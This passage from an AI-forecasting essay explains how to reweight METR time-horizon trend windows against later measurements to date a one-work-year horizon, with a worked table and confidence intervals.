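The AlexNet result, a halving in required compute every 16 months, is an improvement of 68% a year, which Cotra rounded down. In doublings per year, Cotra assumed 0.38, the AlexNet result implies 0.75, and 200% growth equals 1.58. About two thirds of the error therefore came from the AlexNet baseline and a third from the rounding.

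### Weighting several windows

Forecasters who cannot settle on one window can combine several. Lifland and Jurkovic did this by judgement, but a forecaster can also use later data to adjust the weight given to each window. Epoch AI used a related test, comparing curves by how well they predicted scores not used to fit them.

1. Give each window a starting weight, based on how likely the causes of growth in that period are to continue.
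2. Use each window to predict a later measurement, and multiply its weight by the probability of the actual result under that prediction.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
4. Work out a range of dates for each window and combine the ranges in proportion to the weights.

As an example, we can give METR's three trends equal starting weights and set the target at one work-year. The later measurement is Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, which has a 95% interval 3.6 doublings wide, or a standard error of about 0.9 doublings.

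| Starting year | Predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 | Relative probability of the result | New weight | Date of a work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.0 hours | 0.74 | 29% | July 2030 |
| 2023 | 8.0 hours | 0.87 | 33% | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 9.7 hours | 1.00 | 38% | December 2027 |

The weights stay close to one third each because the measurement is too noisy to tell the trends apart. METR's later measurements can add little because they are in the range METR considers unreliable.

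The dates need ranges too. If the waiting time from each window is typically off by about a quarter in either direction, the combined forecast has a median of October 2028 and an 80% interval from August 2027 to January 2031. Averaging the three doubling times with the same weights would give a single date of January 2029, and averaging the growth rates would give September 2028. Both are close to the median, but neither shows that the windows' dates differ by two and a half years.

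The starting weights have a moderate effect on the median. Giving half the weight to the 2019 trend and a quarter to each of the others would move the median about five months later, to spring 2029.

More precise measurements could change the weights much faster. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026, while the rate since April 2024 implied 161.4 and the earlier rate implied 157.5. If the score's published interval covered all the uncertainty, this result would be 21 times as probable under the newer rate as under the earlier one. But individual models also scatter around any trend, and allowing for a typical scatter of two points reduces the ratio to about 4.5.

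Someone who thinks the index and the time horizons track the same progress could divide the 2019 trend's weight by 4.5 on the basis of this result. Its share would fall to 8%, and the median date for a work-year horizon would move from October 2028 to June 2028. Reweighting cannot correct an error that all the windows share. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI, the trend from every window needs five more doublings, and the median under the original weights moves from October 2028 to July 2030.
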